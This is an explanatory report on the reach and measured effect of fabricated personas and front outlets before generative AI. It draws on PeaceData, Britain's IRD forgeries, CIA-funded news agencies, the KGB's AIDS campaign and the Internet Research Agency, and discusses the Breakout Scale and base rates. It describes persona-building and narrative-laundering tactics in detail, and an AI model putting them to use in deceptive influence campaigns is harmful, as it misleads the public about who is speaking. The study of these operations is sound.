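# How much fabricated personas and front outlets achieved before generative AI

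## Fabricated personas, front outlets and ways to measure their effect

A fabricated persona is an invented person, usually with a photograph and a life story, through whom somebody else speaks or writes. A front outlet is a news site, think tank, radio station or association that hides who runs it. Governments, political groups and commercial firms use both to spread messages to the public without revealing that they are the source. They usually do so as part of an influence operation, which here means an organised effort to change what a target audience thinks or does while hiding who sponsors it.

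Fabricated personas and front outlets deceive people about who is speaking, but what they say may be true. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues count an effort as an influence operation whether its claims are true or false (*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, 2023). Meta, the owner of Facebook, removes such networks for "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", and fake accounts are central to its definition of that offence. The investigator Ben Nimmo told a Canadian parliamentary committee that most of what these networks have posted was ordinary opinion that broke no platform's rules (testimony on openparliament.ca).

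Anyone forecasting the effect of AI-written personas needs to know how many people fabricated personas and front outlets reached before generative AI, and whether they changed any minds. Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to make propaganda cheaper, more fluent and harder to detect. Whether this increases its influence depends on what limited the earlier operations. Language models would help a great deal if those operations lacked good writers, but may change little if they wrote plenty and nobody read it. The older operations are a fair yardstick for the new ones because operators have kept the old devices. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), they typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts.

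### One operation from start to finish

PeaceData, a small operation that Facebook removed on 1 September 2020, followed all the usual steps. Nimmo, François and colleagues reconstructed the operation in *IRA Again*, a report for the network-analysis firm Graphika. Facebook linked PeaceData to people with past ties to the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company known for its fake American accounts around the 2016 US election.

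The operators first invented a staff of two editors-in-chief, two associate editors, a freelance journalist and a communications manager, all with computer-generated faces. The English-language editor, "Jake Sullivan", had two Facebook friends, one of whom was also invented.

The operators then built the outlet, PeaceData. Its first articles, from December 2019, came from left-wing and anti-Western websites, so the site had a political character before it had any writers. The operators later advertised on freelancing sites, at one point offering $75 an article, and got articles from real writers who seem not to have known whom they were working for. Between February and August 2020 the site published more than 500 articles in English and more than 200 in Arabic.

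The personas posted the links. The busiest, "Alex Lacusta", shared articles in Facebook groups for Democratic Socialists, environmentalists and Americans who wanted to leave the Democratic Party. On 19 May the Arabic page posted an item about Franco-Algerian energy exports and got eight likes. The next day it posted the same item in almost the same words and got more than 9,600. Nimmo and colleagues suspected that the popularity was fake.

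The last step was to get into real publications. Popular Resistance, an activist site with roots in the Occupy movement, ran five PeaceData articles, and another site, Citizen Truth, ran one. Nobody has made public how these arrangements came about. Goldstein and colleagues describe other Russian operators who had their invented journalists submit articles directly to legitimate publications.

PeaceData achieved very little. Its English Facebook page ended with 198 likes. When Popular Resistance tweeted one of the articles, two accounts retweeted it and four liked it. Nimmo and colleagues thought fooling the freelancers was its greatest success. But Facebook acted on a tip from the FBI little more than three months after the pages opened, so the case doesn't show how much the operation might have achieved by the November election.

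### Six rungs, from output to behaviour

PeaceData's 700 articles, 9,600 likes and handful of reprints measure different things, but people who ask whether an operation "worked" tend to treat them as the same. It helps to rank outcomes by level.

The lowest level of measurement is output, meaning the articles, accounts and broadcasts the operators produced. Investigators can count these once they have identified the accounts, so the counts leave out operations that nobody has detected.

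The next measure up is potential exposure, the number of people who could have seen the output. Outsiders estimate it from follower counts and group sizes, and the estimates can grow very fast. In a 2022 Carnegie Endowment essay collection on investigating influence operations, João Guilherme Bastos dos Santos gives the example of a WhatsApp group with its full 256 members, each of whom forwards a message to another full group. The message could then reach about 65,500 people, and 16.7 million after one more round. This calculation assumes that everyone forwards the message and that no groups overlap, and it doesn't measure whether anyone read it.

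Engagement, the third rung, means likes, shares, replies and other visible reactions. These show that an account reacted, but the account may be fake, as PeaceData's admirers probably were, and a real person may share an article to mock it. Goldstein and colleagues call clicks and shares inadequate proxies for social influence.

Breakout is the spread of content beyond the operation's own accounts, to other communities, other platforms, the press or politicians. To establish it, an investigator has to trace the content across services that keep separate records, and sometimes through private messages, where outsiders can see almost nothing. If a journalist or politician repeated the story, the investigator also has to show that they got it from the operation.

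Measuring a change of belief requires comparing what people think after seeing a message with what they would have thought without it. People who follow a partisan account mostly agreed with it already, so finding that they share its opinions does not show that it changed their minds. Goldstein and colleagues cite the Soviet Union's claim in the 1980s that the US government had created HIV in a laboratory as a clear case of impact. According to a 2005 study, 27% of African Americans still believed the claim, but that figure does not separate the Soviet contribution from other reasons for the belief.

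Change of behaviour, the highest level of effect, is usually the hardest to measure, because votes are secret and have many causes. One exception came in 2016, when the Internet Research Agency called a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Goldstein and colleagues reason that neither would have taken place without the agency. Observers could count the crowd, but the count didn't show whether the posts had changed anyone's opinion.

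Neither a large output nor a large following shows that an operation changed anyone's mind. The Russian operation Secondary Infektion put forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums and typically drew no reaction from real users. A hyperpartisan Facebook page may have thousands of followers who all agreed with it before they followed it. The people who supply the numbers also often prefer large ones. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, the Internet Research Agency boasted that it had already interfered, but by Nimmo's account in openparliament.ca it had run perhaps 100 Instagram accounts, which were already gone. Intelligence agencies have also inflated the effects of their own operations to impress their superiors and protect their budgets.

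Research on whether influence operations changed beliefs or behaviour was thin for most of the period. *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) drew on a review of 82 studies, published between 1995 and 2020, that compared people exposed to an operation with people who were not. Some operations shifted beliefs or behaviour, and the strongest findings concerned exposure to mass media over years and to social media over days. But 74% of the studies dealt with traditional mass media, some of it open about its origins, such as Russian television in Ukraine. Only one tested a foreign government's attempt to sway a democratic electorate through social media, and it found no effect on beliefs. None compared one tactic with another, so the review contains no estimate of how much an invented author adds to a message's effect.

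### The Breakout Scale

An investigator who has just found an operation cannot wait years for surveys. Nimmo proposed a quicker method, the Breakout Scale, in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, and described it again with more examples in the Carnegie Endowment collection. It grades *potential* impact by how many communities the content has reached and how many platforms carry it, both of which an outsider can observe quickly. A community is a set of like-minded people who get their content from a common source, such as a Facebook group or the readership of a local paper. Platforms include newspapers and celebrities' public statements as well as social media. The scale measures only potential impact because content must reach an audience to influence it, but may still fail to do so after reaching one.

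| Category | Condition | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that only retweet one another |
| Two | Several platforms but no new community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion's forgeries on most days |
| Three | Several platforms, with several communities sharing the content on each | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, when influencers in four places spread its content in late 2020 |
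| Four | Mainstream media report the content uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article with two Internet Research Agency tweets embedded in it |
| Five | Politicians, pop stars or other celebrities amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, unveiling leaked documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
| Six | It causes, or credibly threatens, a direct effect on events, law, policy or diplomacy | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event run by the operation known as Indian Chronicles |

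An operation leaves Category One when it gains a second platform or a second community, and reaches Category Three when it has several platforms and several communities. It reaches Category Four when a journalist carries its claim to new readers without challenging it, even if the article does not endorse the claim. Nimmo ranks celebrities above newspapers because a candidate's remark sets off coverage in many outlets at once, and a musician's remark reaches people who take no interest in news. Category Six instead concerns consequences. An operation that summons two hostile groups to the same place at the same time qualifies, but a vague threat does not.

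By these definitions, PeaceData looks like a Two. It was on Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn, and it shared links with many groups, but hardly any of their members passed them on.

Operations can skip categories. Secondary Infektion stayed at Category Two almost all the time, then jumped straight to Category Five when Corbyn held up its documents before a general election. Nimmo therefore advises grading individual moments rather than whole campaigns. One Spamouflage video went out through a Facebook page with no followers and a cluster of Twitter accounts with cartoon cats for profile pictures (Category Two), while the Venezuelan foreign minister retweeted another to 1.7 million followers (Category Five). A forecaster who records only each operation's peak will overestimate its usual performance. The opposite error is also possible. Nimmo told the Canadian committee that none of Secondary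 Infektion's posts appeared to have reached any real people, which leaves out the Corbyn episode.

The Breakout Scale does not cover the top rungs of the ladder. A Five means that a great many people could have heard a story, but it does not show how many believed it. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) compares six ways of assessing impact and finds that most do not clearly separate potential impact from effective impact. Effective impact is the offline change in attitudes or actions, which usually only research on human subjects can establish. The report rates only two of the six as having clear instructions for use, the Breakout Scale and EU DisinfoLab's own method.

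According to *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, the scale suits campaigns that try to go viral but misses those in which fake personas build relationships and settle into a community. This problem predates AI chatbots. Iranian agents were joining small Israeli WhatsApp groups by 2021, and their work would score near the bottom of the scale regardless of its effect on the groups' members. Investigators still use the scale. OpenAI has put a recent cluster of AI-assisted accounts in Category One, for activity on one platform with no evidence of breakout.

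### Base rates and comparable cases

A base rate is how often, or how strongly, something happened in comparable past cases. Forecasters start from it and then adjust for what is new. Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators have graded 200 past operations and found that 10 got a story into the mainstream press. The base rate is 5%. If 40 operations next year use AI-generated personas, a forecaster's first guess would be that two will do the same.

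Three breakouts would be no surprise, because an unchanged 5% chance produces three or more about one time in three. It produces six or more only about one time in seventy, so six would be good reason to suspect that something has changed. That change could simply be the number of attempts. If AI makes operations so cheap that 120 are run, the same 5% chance produces six breakouts on average, although no single operation has become more likely to break out.

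Choosing comparable cases is harder than the arithmetic. In *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements*, Nimmo and Agranovich (2022) describe the obvious pool, the more than 200 networks that Meta had removed since 2017. These networks came from 68 countries and used at least 42 languages, and one had only three accounts. Two-thirds aimed wholly or partly at audiences in their own country, so a forecaster interested in foreign propaganda would have to set many of them aside.

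The pool also contains only operations that somebody caught. Those that escaped may have been too weak to notice, which would make the true success rate lower than the pool suggests, or too skilful to detect, which would make it higher. Nimmo's testimony that far more operations had failed to reach real people than had succeeded has the same limitation, since it covered only exposed operations.

### The boundary at late 2022

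"Before generative AI" here means before late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public and almost anyone could use a capable text generator. The date is a convention, since a skilled operator could have used machine-written text somewhat sooner. Goldstein and colleagues note that OpenAI had already loosened access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, and that other developers had released slightly weaker models with no restrictions.

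Machine-made faces further blur the line between the periods before and after generative AI. They come from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images while a second tries to tell them from real photographs. The technique dates from 2014, and by 2022 websites offered such faces free or for a small fee, according to OPB's *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations* (2022). In December 2019 Graphika and DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics team, found such faces on dozens of fake accounts in a network linked to the Epoch Media Group, the first large-scale use they knew of. In 2022 Nimmo and Agranovich saw likely examples in more than two-thirds of the networks Meta had removed that year.

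Excluding every operation with a synthetic face would therefore remove most of the record for 2022, for little gain. The faces replaced stolen photographs, which investigators could trace with a reverse image search. Nimmo and Agranovich say the faces did not help networks escape removal, because Meta looks for suspicious behaviour rather than suspicious pictures, though they can only judge from the networks Meta found. Readers may have been easier to fool than Meta, since people in one study could tell real faces from generated ones only half the time, no better than guessing. So AI may explain a little of the older operations' success, but people still wrote the text, including freelancers whom PeaceData paid $75 an article.

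## Archives: fake radio stations, front groups and forgeries before social media

Before the internet, the people who ran fabricated personas had no follower counts or likes, so they judged their audience from evidence such as captured soldiers' answers, foreign newspaper clippings or an angry denial from the target. Historians get most of this evidence from the operators' own files, so the operators decided what was counted as evidence.

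### Der Chef and the soldiers' station

In 1941 the Political Warfare Executive, Britain's secret wartime propaganda agency, began broadcasting to Germany as Gustav Siegfried Eins, supposedly an illegal station inside the country. Sefton Delmer, a journalist who had worked for the BBC's German service, devised the station. Its main character was "Der Chef" (the Chief), an invented officer who swore, professed his patriotism and told pornographic stories about Nazi officials. Peter Seckelmann, a refugee from Berlin, played him from a house in the English village of Aspley Guise.

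According to Smithsonian Magazine, Seckelmann and his fellow writers drew their scripts from interrogations of German prisoners, intelligence reports, bomber crews' debriefings and real German newspapers. The Gestapo thought the Chief had a mobile transmitter and hunted for him across Germany. The police evidently believed in the persona, but their hunt doesn't show how many other people were listening. The programme's end doesn't show this either, because the British staged the Chief's murder on air in 1943 to free his resources for bigger stations aimed at German sailors and soldiers, according to a second Smithsonian Magazine article.

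The soldiers' station, Soldatensender Calais, ran from November 1943 to April 1945, and its broadcasters posed as part of the German military network. Its 500-kilowatt transmitter was ten times as powerful as regulators allowed for any station in the United States. Germany had banned listening to foreign radio in 1939, so the disguise may have been useful even to listeners who saw through it, because a soldier caught by an officer could say he had taken it for a German station.

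The listening figures for Soldatensender Calais come from interrogations of prisoners, who were not a fair sample of the German army. To use invented figures, if a third of the soldiers within range listened, and listeners were twice as likely as other men to be taken prisoner, half of the prisoners would report having listened. Soldiers who had already lost faith in the war would also have been more likely both to tune in and to surrender, so a high share of listeners among prisoners would not show that the station had persuaded men to surrender. Prisoners also depended on their captors, so some may have said what their captors wanted to hear.

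The BBC's German Service, which broadcast openly under its own name, also had difficulty measuring its audience. Nobody can know for sure how many Germans listened, according to a University of Exeter report on a study of the service. Prisoners confirmed that the programmes were popular, and the BBC noted when German newspapers and radio answered its bulletins or reported prosecutions for listening. Because prisoners vouched for both the BBC service and the fake station, we can't tell from their accounts alone how much the invented identity added.

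The histories are not fully reliable either. A study of the radio war published by NYMAS (2003), a New York military-history society, opens with the admission that writers on such subjects tend to favor one side.

### Britain's invented pressure groups

From 1948 to 1977, the British Foreign Office ran a secret anti-communist propaganda unit called the Information Research Department (IRD). The IRD owed much to Delmer's methods, according to *Cheetahs & Liars*, Piers Brendon's review of a book by the historian Rory Cormac.

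Cormac's *UK "Black" Productions* examines declassified files on about 350 IRD operations between 1951 and 1975 that used forged documents or invented groups. Staff spent months on a forgery, matching the letterhead, paper and staples of the organisation they were impersonating. Most of what they wrote was broadly accurate, and they lied mainly about who was writing. Cormac argues that the false source changed how readers interpreted the facts, because an attack on Soviet imperialism reads differently to Africans when it seems to come from fellow Africans.

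The IRD invented a group to suit each audience, and its staff recorded what came of it:

| Invented group | Supposed identity | Output | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Committee for the Investigation of Communist Front Organisations | Think tank with offices in eight cities | At least 20 bulletins, 1959–68, in 500 to 1,000 copies each | Ankara Radio and a Tunisian daily repeated its claims |
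| Freedom for Africa Movement | Neutral French-speaking Africans | About 40 leaflets, 1960–69, in batches of about 300 | The Kenyan press reported one leaflet; Diallo Telli, an African diplomat whom four leaflets attacked, kept his post until 1972 |
| People's Front of East Africa | Pro-Chinese activists in Kenya | A leaflet in 1965 | Many local papers took it as genuine; Kenya's president blamed China |
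| Matopos Club | White Rhodesians opposed to their rebel government | At least 15 leaflets in early 1966 | Officials were impressed and revived the series |
| Committee for European Syndicalist Action | Radical students | A leaflet for a 1968 youth festival in Bulgaria | Local papers denounced the group as real; students did protest there, but Cormac cannot isolate the leaflet's part |

Forty leaflets at 300 copies each come to 12,000 sheets of paper for a whole continent over a decade. Staff posted them to leaders, youth organisations and newspapers and relied on editors to publicise them, but editors seldom did so. By the IRD's own records, only about 35 of the 350 operations (10%) drew any reaction in the press. For most of the others, officials wrote that they had noted no reactions so far.

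That 10% is the nearest thing to a base rate in these archives, because the department recorded its failures as well as its successes. Staff also counted critical coverage, including denunciations in *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, and articles that quoted a document while asking whether it was forged. The share that would reach Category Four on the Breakout Scale must therefore be lower. But the department saw only the press cuttings that reached London, and Cormac thinks that newspapers in the target countries probably reacted in ways it didn't notice.

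Some of the 35 did well. In 1963, after African students in Bulgaria clashed with police, the IRD forged a letter from the Soviet-backed World Federation of Democratic Youth that defended the Bulgarians and called Africans "primitive". Newspapers across Africa attacked the federation, and at least one college protested to it.

In 1974 the department forged a circular in the name of the World Peace Council, another Soviet front, about the expulsion of the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, and sent it to 504 recipients. The council's denial drew attention to its silence on the case and reached more people than the forgery had.

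Both forgeries used the name of a real organisation, which could be discredited or provoked into a denial. An invented group offered neither advantage, but its statements could be ruder. The IRD relied more on invented groups in Africa, where it wanted to attack leaders personally and a forged official communiqué would have had to stay polite.

Officials found it hard to defend the other 90%. Hans Welser, who directed the work, wrote in 1966 that a lack of reaction was disappointing but normal, and that experience showed the operations "quite often do damage". The following year an official refused to pass one of the department's reports to a superior unless it contained something more positive. Ministers then cut the IRD's budget by more than half, and by the mid-1970s its staff conceded they had no accurate measure of their effectiveness.

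When officials claimed an effect on events, they rarely had a comparison to support the claim. They thought a bulletin from their invented think tank had helped persuade Switzerland to ban meetings of Soviet front organisations. They also believed an anonymous letter had contributed to a Gulf ruler's decision in 1972 not to open relations with Moscow. Either government could have had many other reasons.

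Officials sometimes claimed only a small effect for their propaganda. After a failed putsch in Indonesia in 1965, British propagandists blamed the country's communists, and the army then led a purge in which 500,000 people died. The Foreign Office later judged that its propaganda had "marginally contributed", but claiming a larger role in the purge was unlikely to help anyone's career.

The archives also contain successes that depended on a single reader. In February 1964 a Soviet forgery reached Kwame Nkrumah, the president of Ghana, in the form of a letter from a disillusioned American intelligence officer exposing American and British plots against him. Nkrumah was so angry that he wrote to the US president to protest. That looks like a Six on the Breakout Scale, and it needed an audience of one. (Britain's prime minister ordered the IRD to step up its work against Nkrumah four months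 later, so the forgers were only a little ahead of events.)

### News agencies that hid their owners

As the IRD produced fewer forgeries in the early 1970s, it placed more articles that looked like ordinary journalism. Its staff distributed some 650 articles in the year from October 1973, about 100 more than the year before. Cormac attributes the shift to the amount of work forgeries took.

Many of these articles went out through news agencies, several of which the IRD secretly controlled, according to John McEvoy's *Britain's Secret 'Black Propaganda' Operations* (Progressive International, 2026). Lion Features usually filled an issue with two political articles and three harmless ones on subjects such as health or sport. As many as 80 African newspapers used the service in 1972.

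The department also wrote articles that real journalists published under their own names. The most prolific journalist, whom officials called only "Journalist in Vienna", placed 211 articles in Swiss newspapers between October 1972 and September 1973. Officials sent him only two or three pieces a week, or at most 156 a year, so the 211 probably counts some pieces more than once because several papers ran them. For example, at least five Swiss newspapers printed one IRD article about Soviet interest in Iceland. McEvoy's figures include no estimate of how many readers finished that article.

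The CIA worked on a larger scale. In its 1977 inquiry *Worldwide Propaganda Network Built by the C.I.A.*, *The New York Times* counted dozens of publications that the agency had owned, subsidised or influenced over three decades. Former officers told the paper they had worried that American correspondents would pick up planted stories and send them home as news, which suggests they expected some of the stories to spread.

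Forum World Features, a London agency that sold newspapers a weekly packet of articles, was a CIA front. Its managers promised editors that it had no political or national affiliation. Lobster, a British magazine about the intelligence services, quotes an internal report that praised Forum after two years as a respected service and a significant means of countering communist propaganda. The report's writers were judging Forum's standing with editors and offered no evidence about readers.

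Much more is known about one customer, the *Canberra Times*, the newspaper of Australia's capital. *Cold War Propaganda, Forum World Features and the Canberra Times, 1965-1973* (Putnis and Jenks, 2025) examines its use of the service. According to *How CIA propaganda infiltrated the pages of The Canberra Times*, in Pearls and Irritations, the newspaper had new pages to fill and no budget for foreign correspondents, and Forum charged £1,000 a year for exclusive Australian rights. In 1971 the newspaper ran 284 Forum stories, more than five a week. By then 173 newspapers in 65 countries took the service, which still lost money.

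Multiplying 173 newspapers by 284 stories gives about 49,000 placements a year, which is probably too high. Putnis chose to study the *Canberra Times* after a colleague told him how prominent it was in documents from the British archives, so it was probably among the heaviest users. The subscriber count also includes newspapers that bought the packet and printed little of it.

The effect on Canberra's readers is even harder to establish. The paper's proprietor already wanted an anti-communist line, so readers would probably have got similar opinions without the CIA, though perhaps fewer articles about places like Mauritius. Forum supplied cheap, competent copy, and the paper won praise for its foreign coverage.

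John Allan, who ran the paper, apparently didn't know who funded Forum, but he complained to it in 1970 and 1971 that it consistently neglected one side of the argument. The owners cancelled the contract in January 1973, more than two years before the London magazine *Time Out* exposed the CIA connection.

### How the AIDS story travelled

The Soviet claim that American scientists created AIDS is the most famous case in the archives. In July 1983 *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet daily in New Delhi, printed a letter from an anonymous "well-known American scientist and anthropologist". The writer claimed that researchers at Fort Detrick, the US Army's biological research centre in Maryland, had developed the virus, that Americans would next experiment in Pakistan, and that the disease would spread from there to India. The KGB had reputedly founded the newspaper in 1962 to spread disinformation.

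The letter was hard to trace. *Disinformation squared*, Geissler and Sprinkle's 2013 study of the episode, reports that a British journalist concluded in 1986 that *Patriot* had never published it. In 1987 the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, one of the Swiss papers that had run the IRD's articles fifteen years earlier, doubted that the letter existed. Geissler and Sprinkle eventually got a copy from a US State Department official, with the date written in by hand.

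The KGB revived the story two years later. Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring, in the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*, published a telegram that the KGB sent to Bulgaria's security service on 7 September 1985. In it, the KGB asked for help convincing foreigners that AIDS had come from a secret American weapons experiment, and cited the Indian press as if it were independent evidence. On 30 October the Soviet newspaper *Literaturnaya Gazeta* ran the accusation and referred to the *Patriot* letter, presenting a story from a newspaper with KGB ties as foreign news. Later operators repeated this form of narrative laundering online.

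The archives show that at least one person changed his mind, and he explained why. John Seale, a London specialist in venereal disease, wrote in August 1985 that the virus had probably crossed to humans from a monkey. By December he was telling a newspaper that somebody might have manufactured it. In a letter to a medical journal the next year, he said the Soviet articles had led him to take the idea seriously, although he did not accept that they had identified the culprits. Within days of his new view becoming public, Moscow Radio was citing him to English-speaking listeners as a British doctor who had reached the same conclusion.

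Jakob Segal, a Soviet biologist who had retired in East Germany, made the story seem scientific. He argued that somebody had made HIV by splicing together a human virus and a sheep virus. His study circulated as a brochure at a summit of non-aligned countries in Harare, Zimbabwe, in the late summer of 1986, and in the following weeks newspapers in Africa, India and elsewhere reported its thesis. The American network CBS reported the Soviet accusation on its evening news in 1987. In 1989 a documentary featuring Segal aired three times on West German television, and Britain's Channel Four broadcast an English version in 1990. In 1992 Russia's intelligence service acknowledged the KGB's role.

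### How much of the belief was Soviet

The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign* (2020), an interview with Selvage, opens by stating that immense numbers of people came to believe the US government was responsible for AIDS. It cites no survey to support this, and other people were spreading similar stories before the campaign got going.

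Selvage says that in 1983 some gay Americans were already accusing their government of making the AIDS virus. In November 1984 a West German biochemist, writing under a pseudonym, suggested that it had escaped through careless laboratory work, and a Green politician told the West German parliament much the same in January 1985. Some West Berliners blamed the CIA and Ronald Reagan. In Los Angeles, two brothers named Strecker came up with a theory of a plot involving the World Health Organization. According to Selvage, the KGB picked up existing American theories and added the laboratory at Fort Detrick. American conspiracy theorists then cited texts connected with the KGB, which in turn cited the Americans.

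Selvage and Nehring therefore propose using the words "Fort Detrick" as a tracer, since anybody who repeats them has probably met the KGB's version, at least indirectly. The tracer can follow a detail from one text to another, but imperfectly, because the American political cultist Lyndon LaRouche had his own version, in which Soviet agents created the virus at Fort Detrick. It is weaker evidence of persuasion, because a person who already blamed the American government might pick up the laboratory's name without becoming any more convinced.

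The 2005 study found that 27% of African Americans still believed the claim more than twenty years after the *Patriot* letter, but versions of the rumour had also originated in the United States. Black Americans also had reasons for suspicion unrelated to Soviet propaganda. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service watched syphilis progress in black sharecroppers at Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld effective treatment. The KGB told the Bulgarians that Segal's work had resonated particularly in African countries, which an American survey cannot test.

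To isolate the Soviet share, researchers would have had to ask the same question before and after October 1985, both in places where Soviet-inspired articles were common and in places where they were rare. Seale's letter is better evidence of cause than the survey, but it concerns only one man.

Selvage also links the story to deaths in South Africa. President Thabo Mbeki and his health minister came to believe several AIDS conspiracy theories they found on the internet, including the Fort Detrick version, and delayed effective treatment. One estimate is that the delay caused up to 300,000 additional deaths. If the KGB's story played a part in that decision, its effect was enormous. But it was one theory among several, and there is no evidence here that Mbeki would have chosen differently without it.

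### The historians' dispute

Historians agree that the KGB spread the story but disagree about what the Stasi, East Germany's security service, contributed. Geissler and Sprinkle found no Stasi document that mentioned the story before 1986, by which time publications around the world had already described it. They concluded that the Stasi did not direct Segal, had trouble keeping track of him and took credit for successes it had not achieved.

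Selvage and Nehring give the Stasi a larger role. They found that on 6 September 1985, the day before the KGB's telegram to Bulgaria, a Stasi officer opened a file on protecting East German scientists in AIDS research, which apparently mentioned the Segals. The Stasi later gave Segal at least one piece of advice on his study, and claimed to have helped copy the Harare brochure. Selvage and Nehring think it quite possible that the officer was already coordinating with the KGB about Segal in late 1985, perhaps without Segal's knowledge. Segal always said he had started on his own.

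The dispute concerns a few months for which the files are missing, and neither side can settle it. But in both accounts, the Stasi had limited control over how the story spread. Geissler and Sprinkle describe many of the people who promoted it as seemingly independent, and Selvage notes that the KGB was pleased to see foreign journalists repeating the claims without prompting. A forecaster who attributed all of the story's spread to the Stasi and the KGB would overestimate what the agencies could achieve on demand.

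### What survived, and who wrote it

Officers of the Stasi's foreign branch destroyed or lost about 90% of its files in 1989 and 1990, including the dossier on the AIDS campaign. Researchers have never had access to the KGB's foreign intelligence archive. Much of what they know about the campaign therefore comes from Bulgarian copies of messages in which the KGB and the Stasi asked for help. People who want an ally to join a project tend to say it is going well. For instance, the Stasi told the Bulgarians that it had secretly helped pay for the 1989 documentary, but the film's two makers strenuously deny it.

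The British record is fuller but also has gaps. The IRD files that Cormac used became public only in 2019 and 2020, and they leave out the forgeries that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, produced separately against targets such as Egypt and Syria. If MI6 kept the more promising operations for itself, the 10% figure would understate what British forgers could achieve. For the CIA and the KGB, historians have many documented successes but no comparable record of failures, so they cannot calculate a success rate.

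Retired officers fill some gaps in the archives from memory, and their mistakes can last. Most people know the AIDS campaign as "Operation Infektion", a name that comes from Günter Bohnsack, a former Stasi officer whose office was not directly involved. Selvage and Nehring could not find the word in connection with AIDS in the East German or Bulgarian files, where the codename is "Denver". In October 2019, their Google search for the wrong name together with "AIDS" and "KGB" returned 86,700 results.

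## Platform records of the Internet Research Agency

Staff at the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg could see the likes, comments and shares on each post as they arrived, and they compiled reports on them, whereas Britain's forgers had to wait for press cuttings to reach London before they knew whether anyone had noticed their work. After the 2016 US election, the platforms gave the US Senate their own counts for the same accounts, so researchers can study the agency's audience through records that its staff did not write.

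The agency was also unusually well funded, so a shortage of money or writers can explain little of what it failed to do. That makes it a useful case for judging what cheap AI writing would change.

### Staff and money

The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC* (2018), charged 13 Russians and three companies. It describes an agency with hundreds of employees and departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation, IT and finance. Meduza's *Translators, psychologists, and inventors* (2018) cites records showing about 500 employees. *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency* (2018), which DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues wrote at the request of the Senate Intelligence Committee, puts the number at over a thousand. Many of these employees wrote for Russian or Ukrainian audiences. The group that ran the American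 accounts was known internally as the "translator project" and had just over 80 staff by July 2016.

In September 2016 the agency asked its funder for more than 73 million roubles, or over $1.25 million, for the month. The request covered all of Project Lakhta, which targeted Russia, Ukraine and the European Union as well as the United States. The money came from companies controlled by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to Vladimir Putin. In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Holt (2018) used the chief accountant's files to show that the project spent about 720 million roubles, or $12 million, in 2016.

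No published figure separates out the agency's spending on its American accounts. If that spending was proportional to staff, 80 out of about 500, the accounts cost roughly $2 million a year. This is a guess, and the true figure could be a good deal higher if the agency paid English speakers more.

Prigozhin kept paying after the election. Spending rose slightly in 2017, and in June 2018, four months after the indictment, the accountant submitted a monthly budget of more than 114 million roubles. Prigozhin may have been pleased with the results. But his companies also held state contracts to feed Russian schoolchildren and soldiers, so he may have cared more about pleasing the government than about any effect on Americans.

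### How staff built the personas

The staff who posted, known as specialists, worked day and night shifts to match American time zones and used lists of American holidays. Managers told them how many accounts to run and how to mix text, graphics and video. They also assigned a main account to post the material and auxiliary accounts to link to it and repost it. Reviewers checked whether the posts sounded American. In September 2016 one reviewer faulted the specialist who ran Secured Borders, an anti-immigration Facebook group, for criticising Hillary Clinton too rarely.

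The agency also did field research. Two employees toured nine US states in June 2014, after lying on their visa applications. Two years later, staff posing as Americans talked to a real activist in Texas, who advised them to concentrate on "purple states" such as Colorado, Virginia and Florida, where either party could win. They followed the advice and began using the term themselves.

The agency's specialists often began with material that had no political purpose. The Instagram account @army_of_jesus_ apparently opened in January 2015 with jokes about Kermit the Frog. It switched to *The Simpsons* that August and, after 915 posts, to religion in January 2016. By March one of its pictures of Jesus had 87,750 likes, more than any other Instagram post the agency made before the election. Staff posted the same picture again in June and got 84,469 likes. DiResta and colleagues suspect that the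 agency dropped the Kermit theme because it drew too little interest, but wanted to keep the followers.

Another account posted local news from Jackson, Mississippi, for almost exactly a year, stopped, and returned the day after the election as a page for black gun owners. The change came so close to the anniversary that DiResta and colleagues wondered whether the agency held annual reviews.

Blacktivist, which posed as part of the Black Lives Matter movement, collected 1.4 million reactions on Facebook (the angry, sad and laughing faces counted separately from likes), the most of any of the agency's pages. It and similar accounts posted mostly about black culture and police violence and barely mentioned the election until shortly before the vote. On 3 November 2016, the agency paid to promote a Blacktivist post telling readers that a vote for Jill Stein, the Green candidate, was not wasted.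 Similar accounts told black Americans to stay at home rather than vote.

The Twitter account @TEN_GOP could be partisan from the start because it claimed to belong to the Republican Party of Tennessee. It attracted more than 100,000 followers, and its tweets were retweeted 65,751 times on election day. Newspapers quoted several of the agency's accounts as if they were ordinary Americans.

The agency took much of its successful content from others. Staff put their logos on memes that Americans had already made popular, and copied headlines word for word, which probably hid their weak English. Their most-liked Instagram picture, with 254,179 likes in June 2017, was originally an advertisement for a black-owned American leather-goods company. A language model could have written better English for them, but copying was already an easy way around the problem.

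Most of the personas still ended up obscure, even though the specialists who ran them had colleagues, a budget and a review system. DFRLab's *Matching Mueller's Explosive Indictment* (2018) notes that prosecutors concentrated on the groups that did well. Of the 81 Facebook pages in the Senate's data, 33 had more than 1,000 followers, and 19 had about 2,000 combined. On Instagram, 12 of 133 accounts had more than 100,000 followers.

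### What each platform counted

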